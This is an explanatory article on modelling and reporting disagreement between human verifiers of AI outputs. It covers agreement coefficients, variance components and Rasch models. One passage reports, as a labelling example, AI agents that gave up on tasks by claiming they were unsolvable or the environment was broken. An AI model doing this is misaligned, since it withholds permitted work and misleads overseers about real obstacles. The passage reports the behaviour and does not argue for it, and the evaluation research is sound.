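# Variation between human verifiers: how to model it, stratify it and report it

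## What a verifier's verdict is, and why verdicts differ

In human verification, people check what an AI system produces. Developers use it to test systems before release, and also to test the automated graders that now do much of the checking. Two competent people often disagree about the same output. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, gives a simple example in a Hindustan Times opinion article. A public-service chatbot correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline.

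The two reviewers differ over what the answer was for, which nobody had told them. Neither has misread anything, and they would probably agree on every factual statement about the answer, including that it mentions no deadline.

The same disagreement appears in large, real evaluations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed about 61,000 verdicts from 186 physicians, each on whether an AI answer to a health question met one written criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Physicians also disagree on plainer questions, such as whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians faced roughly that question, and any two of them agreed on average on 80 to 89% of answers, depending on which model had written the answers. Some of that agreement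 would be expected by chance, because two of the models were wrong most of the time and physicians who mostly said "wrong" would often have matched. Agreement coefficients try to correct for this.

### The terms

A verifier is a person who judges whether an output is correct, safe or good enough. Researchers also call verifiers raters, annotators, graders or readers, mostly depending on the field. An item is a single output or case that a verifier judges. A verdict is the verifier's judgment of an item, which may be a pass or fail, a category or a score.

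Ground truth is the correct answer for an item, where one exists. A reference label is the answer a study records and treats as ground truth, whether or not it is correct. People often confuse the two, which causes a lot of the confusion about disagreement. A reference label usually comes from a verifier, often an expert, so it is another verdict with a more official status. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) likewise describes the reference annotation for data that people read from financial documents as "itself a measurement", with its own errors and unclear cases.

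Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that a team with the ground truth for every item would not need annotators. They add that partial knowledge is still possible. For example, someone who cannot name the species of a tree in a photograph can be quite sure that "strawberry" is the wrong label. In much verification, the verifier can likewise rule out bad answers without being able to produce the right one.

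A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it captures what the study set out to measure. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms heavy every morning is reliable but not valid. Similarly, a group of verifiers can give consistent verdicts that don't capture what the study set out to measure.

### Four sources of difference

The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into factors of the data, the task and the annotator. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of trouble in annotation, based on 132 publications and ten interviews. For verification, four causes cover most cases, and they are similar to those that Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) include in their statistical model in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*.

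Sometimes verdicts differ because the item is ambiguous. Chew and colleagues give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which either the bird or the cage might be the talker. They also treat "false" as the right verdict on the claim that a recent study proves that coffee cures depression, but "unverifiable" is easy to defend because the claim does not identify the study. In other cases the instructions are incomplete, as with the chatbot, where no rule covered whether omissions count. Harvey and colleagues separate these two cases because better instructions fix the second but cannot supply information missing from the item.

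In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged the questions in HealthBench, the dataset that Borgohain and Mariathas studied, by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physician verifiers split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, against 13.2% where the tags recorded no uncertainty. They split on 13.4% where the medicine itself was unsettled but nothing was missing from the question. So physicians can apparently agree on how to judge an answer about an open medical question, as long as they know what the situation is. However, the tags account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

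Other differences between verifiers persist from item to item. Verifiers may differ in severity, which is a stable tendency to judge strictly or leniently. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found that people who labelled the emotions in short texts ranged from restrictive (few labels) to expansive (many labels), and that the pattern recurred across items, though the paper warns against reading it as a personality trait. Verifiers may also differ in knowledge. Chew and colleagues imagine two people repeatedly judging the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one with medical knowledge says "true" every time, and the other says "false" every time. Strictness and ignorance should produce different patterns of error, because a strict verifier errs towards failing items, while an ignorant one can err in either direction.

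In the HealthBench data, a few unusual verifiers don't seem to account for most of the disagreement. Which physician gave the verdict explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, the overall rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 of a percentage point. Physicians grading against written criteria may well be more alike than verifiers in general, so the 2.4% figure may not hold for other verifiers. Missing verdicts can also be mistaken for harsh ones. One annotator in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* looked out of step with the others, in large part because that annotator had supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items.

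Verifiers may also apply different standards, each of which a reasonable person could defend. Chew and colleagues give the example of the remark "You're being ridiculous". One person finds it offensive every time they read it, another never does, and both would stand by their verdicts on reflection. The two chatbot reviewers also differ in this way, and it seems that some of the physicians in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of medical AI systems in Chinese, do too. Their agreement was weakest on responses that often sounded broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when the patient should seek emergency care or what the follow-up plan was. One doctor may count an implicit threshold as present, while another wants it stated.

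A severe verifier marks everything down somewhat, whereas a verifier with a different standard marks down particular kinds of item and can usually explain why in terms that the other verifier recognises, even while disagreeing. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, looked for a similar distinction by having annotators review and classify their own disagreements. The annotators called most of the disagreements that remained after this review subjective, meaning that they still disagreed but accepted that the other reading rested on a valid understanding of the comment and the labelling scheme. A raw count of mismatched verdicts can therefore overstate how much people disagree. Depending on the question, the annotators had initially chosen exactly the same answers for between 34% and 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and set aside answers that were different but compatible,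 the figure was at least 72% for every question.

Finally, the same verifier can waver from one day to the next. Someone who knows perfectly well that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is may, when tired, mark the claim false. Fatigue is only part of it, though, because experts waver on hard items too. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists looked again, after six months, at biopsies on which they had already reported. They repeated their own diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers, but in only 53% of cases of atypia, where the cells look abnormal without being cancerous. An expert's second opinion of their own first opinion was, for those borderline cases, not far from a coin toss. (There were more than two possible diagnoses, so chance alone would have done worse.)

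### Differences between verifiers and within one

Verifiers can disagree with one another because they differ in severity, knowledge and standards. A single verifier may also waver, giving the same item different verdicts at different times. Ambiguity can cause both kinds of variation. Chew and colleagues give the example of "Oh, that's just perfect", which may or may not be sarcastic. Two people who read the remark without its context may disagree about it, and each may also change their mind on a second reading.

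Steady disagreement and wavering call for different remedies. If two verifiers hold steady, opposed views, asking either of them again adds no information, and a study needs more people to find out how common each view is. If both are wavering, much of the gap between them may be noise, which repeated verdicts from the same two people would reduce.

In one recent study, the differences seem to lie mostly between people. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. They were highly consistent with themselves but considerably less consistent with one another, especially on whether two responses had a similar meaning. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) found a more mixed pattern in a single expert who divided three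 Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each, then repeated the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but changed labels in every myth. This is only one reader, but it suggests that the same person can be consistent on one part of a judgement and inconsistent on another.

Most studies cannot show which kind of difference they have found, because each verifier judges each item only once. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas say they cannot separate a physician's settled view of a case from a passing mood. Repeat checks are rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found 56 reporting one. When they asked researchers about the practice, one replied, "Like, check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done." Another pointed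 out that an annotator's understanding of the concept changes during the work, so a changed verdict is sometimes a better one.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose five verifiers check the chatbot's answer using instructions that list the eligibility rules but don't mention deadlines. All five compare the answer with the rules and pass it, and a sixth verifier with the same instructions would very likely pass it too. If the purpose was to get citizens to apply in time, all five are wrong even though they agree. Tallam makes the same argument about five people who share a misunderstanding. Harvey and colleagues make it about annotation in general, arguing that annotators can agree with one another while all misreading the concept or all following an unclear instruction in the same way.

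When an item has a single right answer and two verifiers give different ones, at least one of them must be wrong, so disagreement sets a minimum on the amount of error. Agreement doesn't limit the error, since both verifiers can give the same wrong answer. It is still useful because it shows that the verdict depends little on which of these verifiers was asked.

Even this can fail when the group is small. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) revisited a dataset in which annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another. It included 12 items on which the original annotators had been unanimous, and new annotators gave varying answers on those too. The new annotators also explained their choices, and in about 13% of the data, people had given the same label but understood the text differently.

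Teams still rely on agreement because measuring it requires only a second verdict on each item, while measuring accuracy requires a ground truth that is usually missing. Several researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed knew that high agreement did not imply correct labels, but pursued it because third parties expect to see it.

### Checkable facts and standards

How much this matters depends on the question the verifier has to answer. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to examining AI systems' records, distinguishes features with an objective true value from subjective ones. Whether a tool call succeeded (whether the system ran an outside program successfully) has a true value, and so does the number of messages in a conversation. A program or one careful person can often determine these, perhaps with a second person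 to catch lapses of attention. Harmfulness, quality and tone count as subjective, and Dubois and colleagues say that these need several human graders, who will often disagree.

"Subjective" is a slightly misleading word for the second group, because it suggests that any verdict is as good as another. Whether an answer is complete enough depends on a standard, but once someone has set the standard, verifiers can apply it well or badly.

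Many verification tasks mix questions of fact with questions of standard. Anyone can check that the chatbot's answer omits the deadline, but whether the omission should fail the answer depends on the standard applied. The worked example in the guide by Dubois and colleagues shows how easily a question of standard can be mistaken for one of fact. They wanted to detect when an AI agent refused a task, considered this "relatively objective", and had a researcher label the examples directly. When they reviewed the results, they found agents that had simply given up, claiming that the task was unsolvable or the environment broken. Whether this counted as refusal couldn't be determined from the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues had to decide, and they widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include such cases.

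A question that mixes a fact with a standard is therefore often better split in two. Verifiers should nearly always agree on "does the response state the deadline?", and if they do not, someone has made a mistake. Any remaining disagreement on "is the response good enough?" is then about the standard. Tallam argues that the institution that runs the system should set that standard. For example, whether a customer-service bot should offer a refund at once or push for troubleshooting first is a business policy, so it makes little sense to decide it by majority vote among hired annotators.

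### Two responses to disagreement

A team whose verifiers disagree can try to remove the disagreement by training the verifiers, tightening the rubric (the written criteria for judging), or having someone settle the disputed items. In many cases this is plainly right. If a verifier overlooked a date on the page, nobody gains from preserving that verdict as a perspective. If the instructions didn't mention deadlines, the team should rewrite the instructions and then recheck the earlier items.

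The other response is to measure the disagreement and report it as part of the result. Plank, who proposed the term "human label variation" in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), argues that the variation carries information and that researchers should keep it, since some of it arises where two or more answers are plausible. On this view, a chatbot that half of the verifiers pass and half fail differs from one that everybody finds mediocre, and a single label would hide the difference.

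The choice depends largely on where the disagreement came from. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who attributed widespread disagreement to careless work and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although disagreement on that scale more likely came from unclear instructions or items that nobody could label. Even a team that plans to remove its disagreements needs the separate verdicts to find out what kind they are. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* therefore recommends keeping the original annotations alongside the settled one, and recording an illegible field as illegible instead of inventing a value for it.

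## From agreement coefficients to variance components

A team that has kept each verifier's verdicts separate can start with percentage agreement, the share of items on which two verifiers gave the same verdict. It is easy to compute, but verifiers can score well without paying attention to the items. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, from the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, gives an example in which two people who should be checking pictures for guitars instead each roll a die and answer "guitar" only on a six. They agree 72% of the time.

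### Cohen's kappa and rare verdicts

Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that two verifiers would reach if each handed out verdicts at random but kept their own overall pass rate:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. Kappa is therefore 1 when verifiers agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

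Suppose that two verifiers check the same 100 chatbot answers, and each of them fails seven.

| | Verifier B passes | Verifier B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A passes | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Verifier A fails | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The two verifiers gave the same verdict on 90 of the 100 answers, so pₒ is 0.90. Chance agreement, pₑ, is 0.93 × 0.93 for two passes plus 0.07 × 0.07 for two fails, or about 0.87. Kappa is then 0.03 / 0.13, or about 0.23. With 45 joint passes, 45 joint fails and the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 90%, but pₑ would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

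Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa against prevalence (how common positive cases are) for evaluators of differing accuracy. The paradox begins to appear in every scenario once prevalence passes 60%. A system nearly ready for release presumably passes far more than 60% of its checks, so its developers should expect to see the paradox.

But the low figure partly reflects real disagreement about which answers to fail. Verifier B failed only two of the seven answers that verifier A failed. That should worry a team that uses verifiers to catch bad answers, and the 90% agreement figure doesn't show it. If the team only wants to know how often a second verifier would have changed the recorded verdict, the 90% figure is more useful.

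Kappa is uninformative when one verifier never uses the rare verdict. If A passes everything, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal B's pass rate, so kappa is exactly zero however often the two agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.000 in subsets where one annotator chose the dominant class every time. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the reported kappa is 0.00 for both. The second zero looks like a software convention, because the formula gives 1 for perfect agreement, or an undefined 0/0 if every score is the same.

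Both papers also report Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement, pₑ, differently. For two possible verdicts, pₑ for AC1 is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of fails. In the table above, q is 0.07, so pₑ is 0.13 for AC1, compared with 0.87 for kappa, and AC1 is 0.89.

These two figures for "chance" describe different things. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains that nobody observes chance agreement, so it has to be derived from an assumed model of how people would give verdicts if the agreement of interest were absent, and kappa and AC1 use different models. The paper cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 therefore changes what the study estimates rather than correcting the original estimate. The safest course is probably to print the two-by-two table itself, which has only four numbers.

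### More than two verifiers, and scores instead of passes

Cohen's kappa works for two verifiers and unordered categories. On a scale from 1 to 5, it treats ratings of 1 and 2 as the same level of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the distance between the two ratings, often squared.

Krippendorff's alpha is more general. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives it as

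α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, calculated by pairing verdicts regardless of item. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement, using match or mismatch for categories and usually the squared difference for scores. Alpha works with any number of verifiers, even when some verdicts are missing.

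For numerical scores, many fields use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is a share of variance. Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, start from a simple model in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, an item effect, a verifier effect and a residual. Each of the three effects has a variance, written V here, and two versions of the ICC follow:

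ICC for consistency = V(item) / [V(item) + V(residual)]

ICC for agreement = V(item) / [V(item) + V(verifier) + V(residual)]

They differ only in whether differences in severity between verifiers count as error. For example, three verifiers might score the same four chatbot answers out of ten.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Pass rate at a pass mark of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
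| Verifier A | 8 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 100% |
| Verifier B | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 50% |
| Verifier C | 7 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 75% |

All three verifiers rank the answers identically, with B always two points below A and C always one point below A. The item variance is 3.33, the verifier variance is 1 and the residual variance is 0. The ICC for consistency is therefore 3.33 / 3.33 = 1, and the ICC for agreement is 3.33 / 4.33 = 0.77.

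Other coefficients give different values for these twelve scores. No two verifiers gave any answer the same score, so exact agreement is 0%. Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences is 0.71. If we convert the scores to pass or fail, Cohen's kappa is 0.50 for B and C, and zero for both pairs that include A, who passes everything.

All of these values are correct. If the team wants to pick the best answer, any of the three verifiers will do, and the ICC for consistency is the relevant figure. If it wants to know whether the chatbot meets a standard, the pass rate ranges from 50% to 100% depending on the verifier, so an ICC of 1 would be badly misleading. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both the ICC for consistency and the ICC for agreement whenever verifiers differ systematically. A gap between the two is a sign of such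 differences.

### Why "moderate" carries little information

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word. On the best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one from 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints this scale beside Altman's slightly adapted version. A kappa of 0.15 is "slight" on Landis and Koch's scale and "poor" on Altman's. Guidelines for the ICC also differ. An ICC of 0.72 is "good" under Cicchetti's 1994 guideline and "moderate" under Koo and Li's 2016 guideline.

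The choice of coefficient can also change the verbal label given to the same ratings. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first is "moderate" and the second is "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying that scale to AC1, because the scale was made for kappa and the two coefficients aren't comparable.

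A deeper problem is that the coefficients depend on the items as well as the verifiers. If the four answers in the example had been closer in quality, with an item variance of 0.33 instead of 3.33, and A, B and C had kept the same habits, the ICC for agreement would have fallen from 0.77 to 0.25. A study can therefore raise its ICC without training its verifiers, by including some terrible answers and some excellent ones. The kappa paradox is much the same effect with two categories.

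The original 0.77 also counts as "excellent" on Cicchetti's scale, although the three verifiers would have reported pass rates of 50%, 75% and 100%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the team will use the result. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog gives no general threshold for the same reason, but it would consider data unacceptable if the verifiers accounted for more of the variance in scores than the items did.

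### Generalizability theory

An evaluation usually compares several AI systems, but a two-way split between items and verifiers does not include them. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser introduced generalizability theory in 1963 for measurements with several sources of error. They treated the observed conditions as a sample from all the conditions the researcher might have used. Researchers can use the theory to estimate how well a result from one set of questions and verifiers would generalize to others.

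Suppose several chatbots answer the same questions and every verifier scores every answer. An item is now a question put to all the chatbots. Stanford AIMS Lab divides the variance in this design into seven components.

| Component | What it means for the chatbots |
|---|---|
| System | Some chatbots are better than others |
| Item | Some questions are harder for every chatbot |
| Verifier | Some verifiers are more severe |
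| System × item | A chatbot is unusually good or bad on a particular question |
| System × verifier | A verifier likes or dislikes one chatbot beyond their general severity |
| Item × verifier | A verifier is unusually strict on a particular question, such as one about deadlines |
| System × item × verifier, with residual noise | A verifier departs from all of the above on one answer |

The system × verifier component is the one most likely to mislead a comparison between systems. Suppose verifier A gives the first chatbot 8 and the second 6, while verifier B gives them 6 and 8. Both verifiers average 7, so neither is more severe, and both chatbots also average 7. If the team had hired only one of these verifiers, it would have found a clear winner, but which chatbot won would have depended on the verifier.

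Just as there are two ICCs, there are two coefficients here. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) sets out both. The relative coefficient serves for rankings. For a single verdict on a single item, it is

V(system) / [V(system) + V(system × item) + V(system × verifier) + V(residual)]

where the residual includes the three-way interaction. General severity drops out, because a severe verifier marks all the chatbots down equally. The absolute coefficient is for decisions about level, such as whether a chatbot is good enough to release, and its denominator also contains the item, verifier and item × verifier components. When a study averages over several items or verifiers, it divides the matching error components by those numbers.

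The number of components grows quickly as factors are added. Three factors give seven components, and four give 15, as in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring. The depression study has five factors, which give 31. Few teams checking a chatbot will want that many, but they should at least know which components their design cannot separate.

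### Estimating the components

The oldest method uses mean squares, which measure how far averages are from each other. In the three-verifier example, the four answers average 7, 5, 4 and 8. The variance of those averages is 3.33, and multiplying it by the 3 verifiers gives a mean square for items of 10. The verifiers average 7, 5 and 6, with a variance of 1, and multiplying by the 4 answers gives a mean square for verifiers of 4. The residual mean square is zero because the item and verifier effects reproduce every score exactly.

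Averages of noisy scores would spread out somewhat even if all the answers were equally good. For this reason each mean square contains some residual variance, and theory gives the expected amounts:

Mean square for items ≈ V(residual) + (number of verifiers) × V(item)

Mean square for verifiers ≈ V(residual) + (number of items) × V(verifier)

Solving these gives an item variance of (10 − 0) / 3 = 3.33 and a verifier variance of (4 − 0) / 4 = 1. With real data, the subtraction sometimes gives a negative estimate, even though a variance cannot be negative. This is quite common when the true variance is near zero, and analysts normally report the estimate as zero. The depression study kept its negative estimates while solving for the other components and replaced them with zero only for reporting.

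The other common method is a mixed model, which treats the item and verifier effects as draws from normal distributions and finds the variances that fit the data best. It copes more easily when each verifier has seen only some of the items, as is usually the case. It also extends to pass/fail verdicts by modelling the log-odds of a pass. The residual variance on that scale is fixed at π²/3. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog notes that, as a result, the ICC tends to come out somewhat higher than by other methods and can't reach 1 even when all the verifiers agree perfectly. Anyone comparing an ICC for scores with an ICC for passes should check which scale each one uses.

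Estimating each verifier's severity separately and then taking the variance of the estimates overstates the true variance between verifiers, because each estimate contains error and the errors spread the estimates further apart. Stanford AIMS Lab shows the same effect for estimates of AI systems' ability. The inflation is worst where each verifier has judged only a few items.

### Why interactions need repeated verdicts

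In these models, a verifier's consistent objection to a particular answer is an interaction between verifier and item, while wavering is residual noise. Suppose the item and verifier effects together predict a score of 6, and the verifier gives 4. Either the interaction or noise could explain the gap. If each verifier judges each item only once, the two can't be separated, and the residual mean square estimates only the sum of their variances. Adding verifiers or items doesn't help, because each new combination has its own unknown interaction and noise.

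Repeated verdicts separate the interaction from the noise. If the verifier gives 4, 4 and 4 on three occasions, the departure from 6 is an interaction, and if they give 4, 7 and 7, it is mostly noise. The variation among repeats by the same verifier on the same item estimates the noise variance, and subtracting this from the combined variance leaves the interaction variance. The repeats have to be far enough apart that verifiers don't remember their earlier verdicts.

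The problem is more obvious with pass/fail verdicts. If a verifier judges an answer once and passes it, the estimated chance of a pass is 100%, whether that verifier would pass the answer every time or six times in ten. In a simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab, the estimated interaction was badly inflated with one trial per combination and approached the true value only with repeated trials.

The 2.4% of variation that Borgohain and Mariathas traced to the identity of the physician is a verifier component, which measures how much physicians differ in average strictness. A physician who is strict about emergency advice and relaxed about medication could be average overall. That pattern would appear in the interaction between physician and item, which can't be separated from noise because the HealthBench data have no repeated verdicts.

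### The many-facet Rasch model

Variance components describe how much verifiers differ as a group. A study needs estimates for individual verifiers to detect, and adjust for, verifier B being two points harsher than verifier A. Educational testing has long used the many-facet Rasch model for this, because examiners also differ in severity and candidates don't choose their examiners. The model, which Linacre set out in 1989, places the quality of the work, the difficulty of the task and the severity of the verifier on one scale.

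Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that an output gets score k rather than the score just below it. θ is the quality of the output, and δ is the difficulty of the criterion or task, since factual accuracy may be harder to score well on than fluency. ρ is the verifier's severity, and τₖ is a threshold that sets how hard it is to move up to score k.

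Suppose verdicts are only pass or fail, and an answer has quality 1, with the difficulty and the threshold at 0. A lenient verifier with a severity of −0.5 gives log-odds of 1.5, or an 82% chance of a pass, while a severe verifier with a severity of 1 gives log-odds of 0, or a 50% chance. Fitting the model estimates all of these values together from the verdicts, so it adjusts a chatbot's estimated quality upward if the chatbot happened to draw severe verifiers.

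Analysts have to choose whether all verifiers share one set of thresholds or each verifier has their own. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate models to human raters and to language models acting as raters, and all the raters in each model share one set of thresholds. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each rater their own set, which also lets them detect centrality, the habit of avoiding both ends of the scale. A rater with this habit has thresholds that lie far apart, so the middle scores cover a wide range of quality.

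"Severity" is easy to misread when a high score means something bad. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed language models on a scale calibrated with human ratings of hate speech, and every model had a lower severity than the median human rater. Raters with low severity on that scale flag content more readily, so in ordinary terms the models were stricter about hate speech than the typical human.

The model also needs overlap between verifiers. If one group scores only the first chatbot and another scores only the second, no model can separate the harshness of a group from the quality of the chatbot it scored. The verifiers need to score some of the same items, or be linked through other verifiers whose items overlap with theirs.

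### Summaries re-ranked

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the model on ratings OpenAI had published from its summarization work. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on factual accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings covered 19 sources of summaries. Most of these were language models trained in various ways, but they also included human-written summaries and a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article.

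At least two raters had scored 371 of the summaries, and their agreement was poor to moderate. Kappa weighted by squared distance ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. On factual accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time and came within one point of each other 77.4% of the time. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappas to skewed ratings, since most raters gave many 7s. This is another example of the kappa paradox. Raters 4, 10 and 12 gave fewer 7s, and the model estimated that they were relatively severe. Rater 10 also favored the middle of the scale, according to the model.

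Adjusting for differences between raters changed the ranking of the systems. By raw average, T5 was the best language model, followed by a model trained directly on news summaries and then one trained with human feedback. After adjustment, two human-feedback models ranked above every other model and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages misrepresent how the systems compare, because lenient raters scored some systems and harsh raters scored others.

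The example shows convincingly that the choice of analysis can change the winner, but it is weaker evidence that the adjusted ranking is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the study a proof of concept. They wanted to fit a single model with system as a factor but could not estimate that model, so they fitted a separate one for each of the 19 sources. A rater's severity in each fit is relative to that fit's own reference point, so quality can be compared across fits only if those reference points are equivalent. The raters' estimated severity also varied from system to system. Some of this variation is probably noise from small samples, but some may be system × verifier interaction, which a single severity value per rater can't capture.

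Rater 10's severe and central scoring contributed to the estimates for one of the two winners. The instructions capped factual accuracy at 5 for any summary that contained even a small claim missing from the source. A rater who checked carefully for such claims would have given 5s where hastier colleagues gave 7s. Nothing in the study shows that rater 10 did this, but if they did, the model would have treated their care as severity and adjusted their scores upwards.

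### A bias that all verifiers share

The Rasch model measures each verifier's severity relative to the other verifiers, because it has no other standard. The same is true of every coefficient and variance component in this section. Suppose that A, B and C all overlooked a missing deadline in each of the four answers, and that every score should have been two points lower. Subtracting 2 from all twelve scores leaves every mean square unchanged, so both ICCs stay the same. Only the overall average changes, and nothing in the data shows that the original scores were too high.

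A shared bias can even make verifiers look more reliable. Suppose the three verifiers favor long answers, and that answers 1 and 4, the long ones, each got two undeserved points. Without those points, the answers would average 5, 5, 4 and 6, the item variance would be 0.67, and the ICC for agreement would be 0.40. The shared bias raises the ICC to 0.77, because the formula counts a difference between items as a real difference in quality whenever all the verifiers perceive it.

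To find such a bias, a team needs information from outside the verdicts or a different way of collecting them. Stanford AIMS Lab discusses automated judges that favour whichever of two responses comes first. Two judges with this bias can agree with each other perfectly, but swapping the order of the responses makes each of them contradict itself. The same check would work on people. A shared misreading of the instructions has no equally simple check, so the team has to compare the verdicts with a trusted reference, if it has one.

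A study of advertising reviewers at Google, described by the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, shows that choosing labelling tools by agreement alone can favour tools that produce less accurate verdicts. Reviewers using the original tools agreed with one another more than a reference group of experts did, on both kappa and the ICC, but appeared to flag too many advertisements as breaking the rules. Reviewers using new tools agreed with one another considerably less, although their pooled verdicts were much closer to those of the experts.

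## When disagreement is error and when it is a different defensible judgement

Variance components measure how much verifiers differ, but a team still has to decide what to do about the differences. When one reviewer passes the chatbot's answer and another fails it, one of them may have made a mistake, or both may have judged well by different standards. A mistake needs correcting, but if both judgements are sound, changing one to match the other discards true information about the answer.

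### One right label or several

On the traditional view, disagreement is noise around a true label. The argument has four steps:

1. Each item has one right label.
2. Every verifier is trying to give that label.
3. A verdict that differs from it is therefore a mistake, whether the cause was a hard item, the verifier's habits or a bad day.
4. So a team should combine or correct the verdicts until one label remains.

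This argument is convincing for checkable facts. A tool call either succeeded or failed, and a verifier who got it wrong has no perspective worth preserving. The argument's weak point is step 1, which teams usually assume without checking. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) finds the same assumption in standard machine learning textbooks.

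They also describe the opposing tradition. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement between annotators is a signal, and proposed turning the annotations on each item into a distribution over labels. Plank's "human label variation" covers similar ground in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, and other researchers speak of perspectivism. Their argument also has four steps:

1. Some items have more than one reasonable reading, or call for a standard on which reasonable people differ.
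2. A competent verifier who follows the instructions can then choose either of two labels and stand by the choice on reflection.
3. A single label records one of these judgements and hides the other.
4. So a team should keep the verdicts separate and treat the share of verifiers behind each label as information about the item.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and the usual evidence for that step is weaker than it looks. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) cites ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, in which disagreement persisted on most items. But a persistent split does not rule out error, because 100 annotators who each slipped one time in five would also split about 80 to 20. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports that annotators who could choose several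 labels chose just one in 83% of responses. Much of the variation therefore seems to lie between annotators who had each settled on one label, but someone who has misread a sentence can be just as decided as someone who has read it well.

The view that disagreement is error and the view that it is defensible judgement conflict only if someone applies one of them to every verdict. Gruber and colleagues treat disagreement as a mixture of plausible differences and mistakes, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues want to remove the mistakes and keep the differences. An item can have two defensible labels and a third that is wrong, and it is difficult to tell which is which.

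### Inferring subjectivity from disagreement

Gruber and colleagues, citing Basile and colleagues (2021), note that researchers often decide how much disagreement to respect by how subjective they take the task to be. This can become circular if researchers infer from the disagreement that the task is subjective, then conclude that the disagreement is legitimate without looking for mistakes.

In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) used human verdicts on five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts related to a German state election. For the two questions on which Krippendorff's alpha reached 0.667, they took the majority verdict as the reference label. For the other three, they took the low alpha to reflect "inherent ambiguity and/or subjectivity" and tested how well AI models matched the distribution of verdicts. That explanation is plausible for the question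 of whether a post was intolerant, where alpha was 0.48. But alpha also falls when annotators are careless, when the instructions are poor or when one verdict is rare, and Ruiz and colleagues report no check that would distinguish between these causes.

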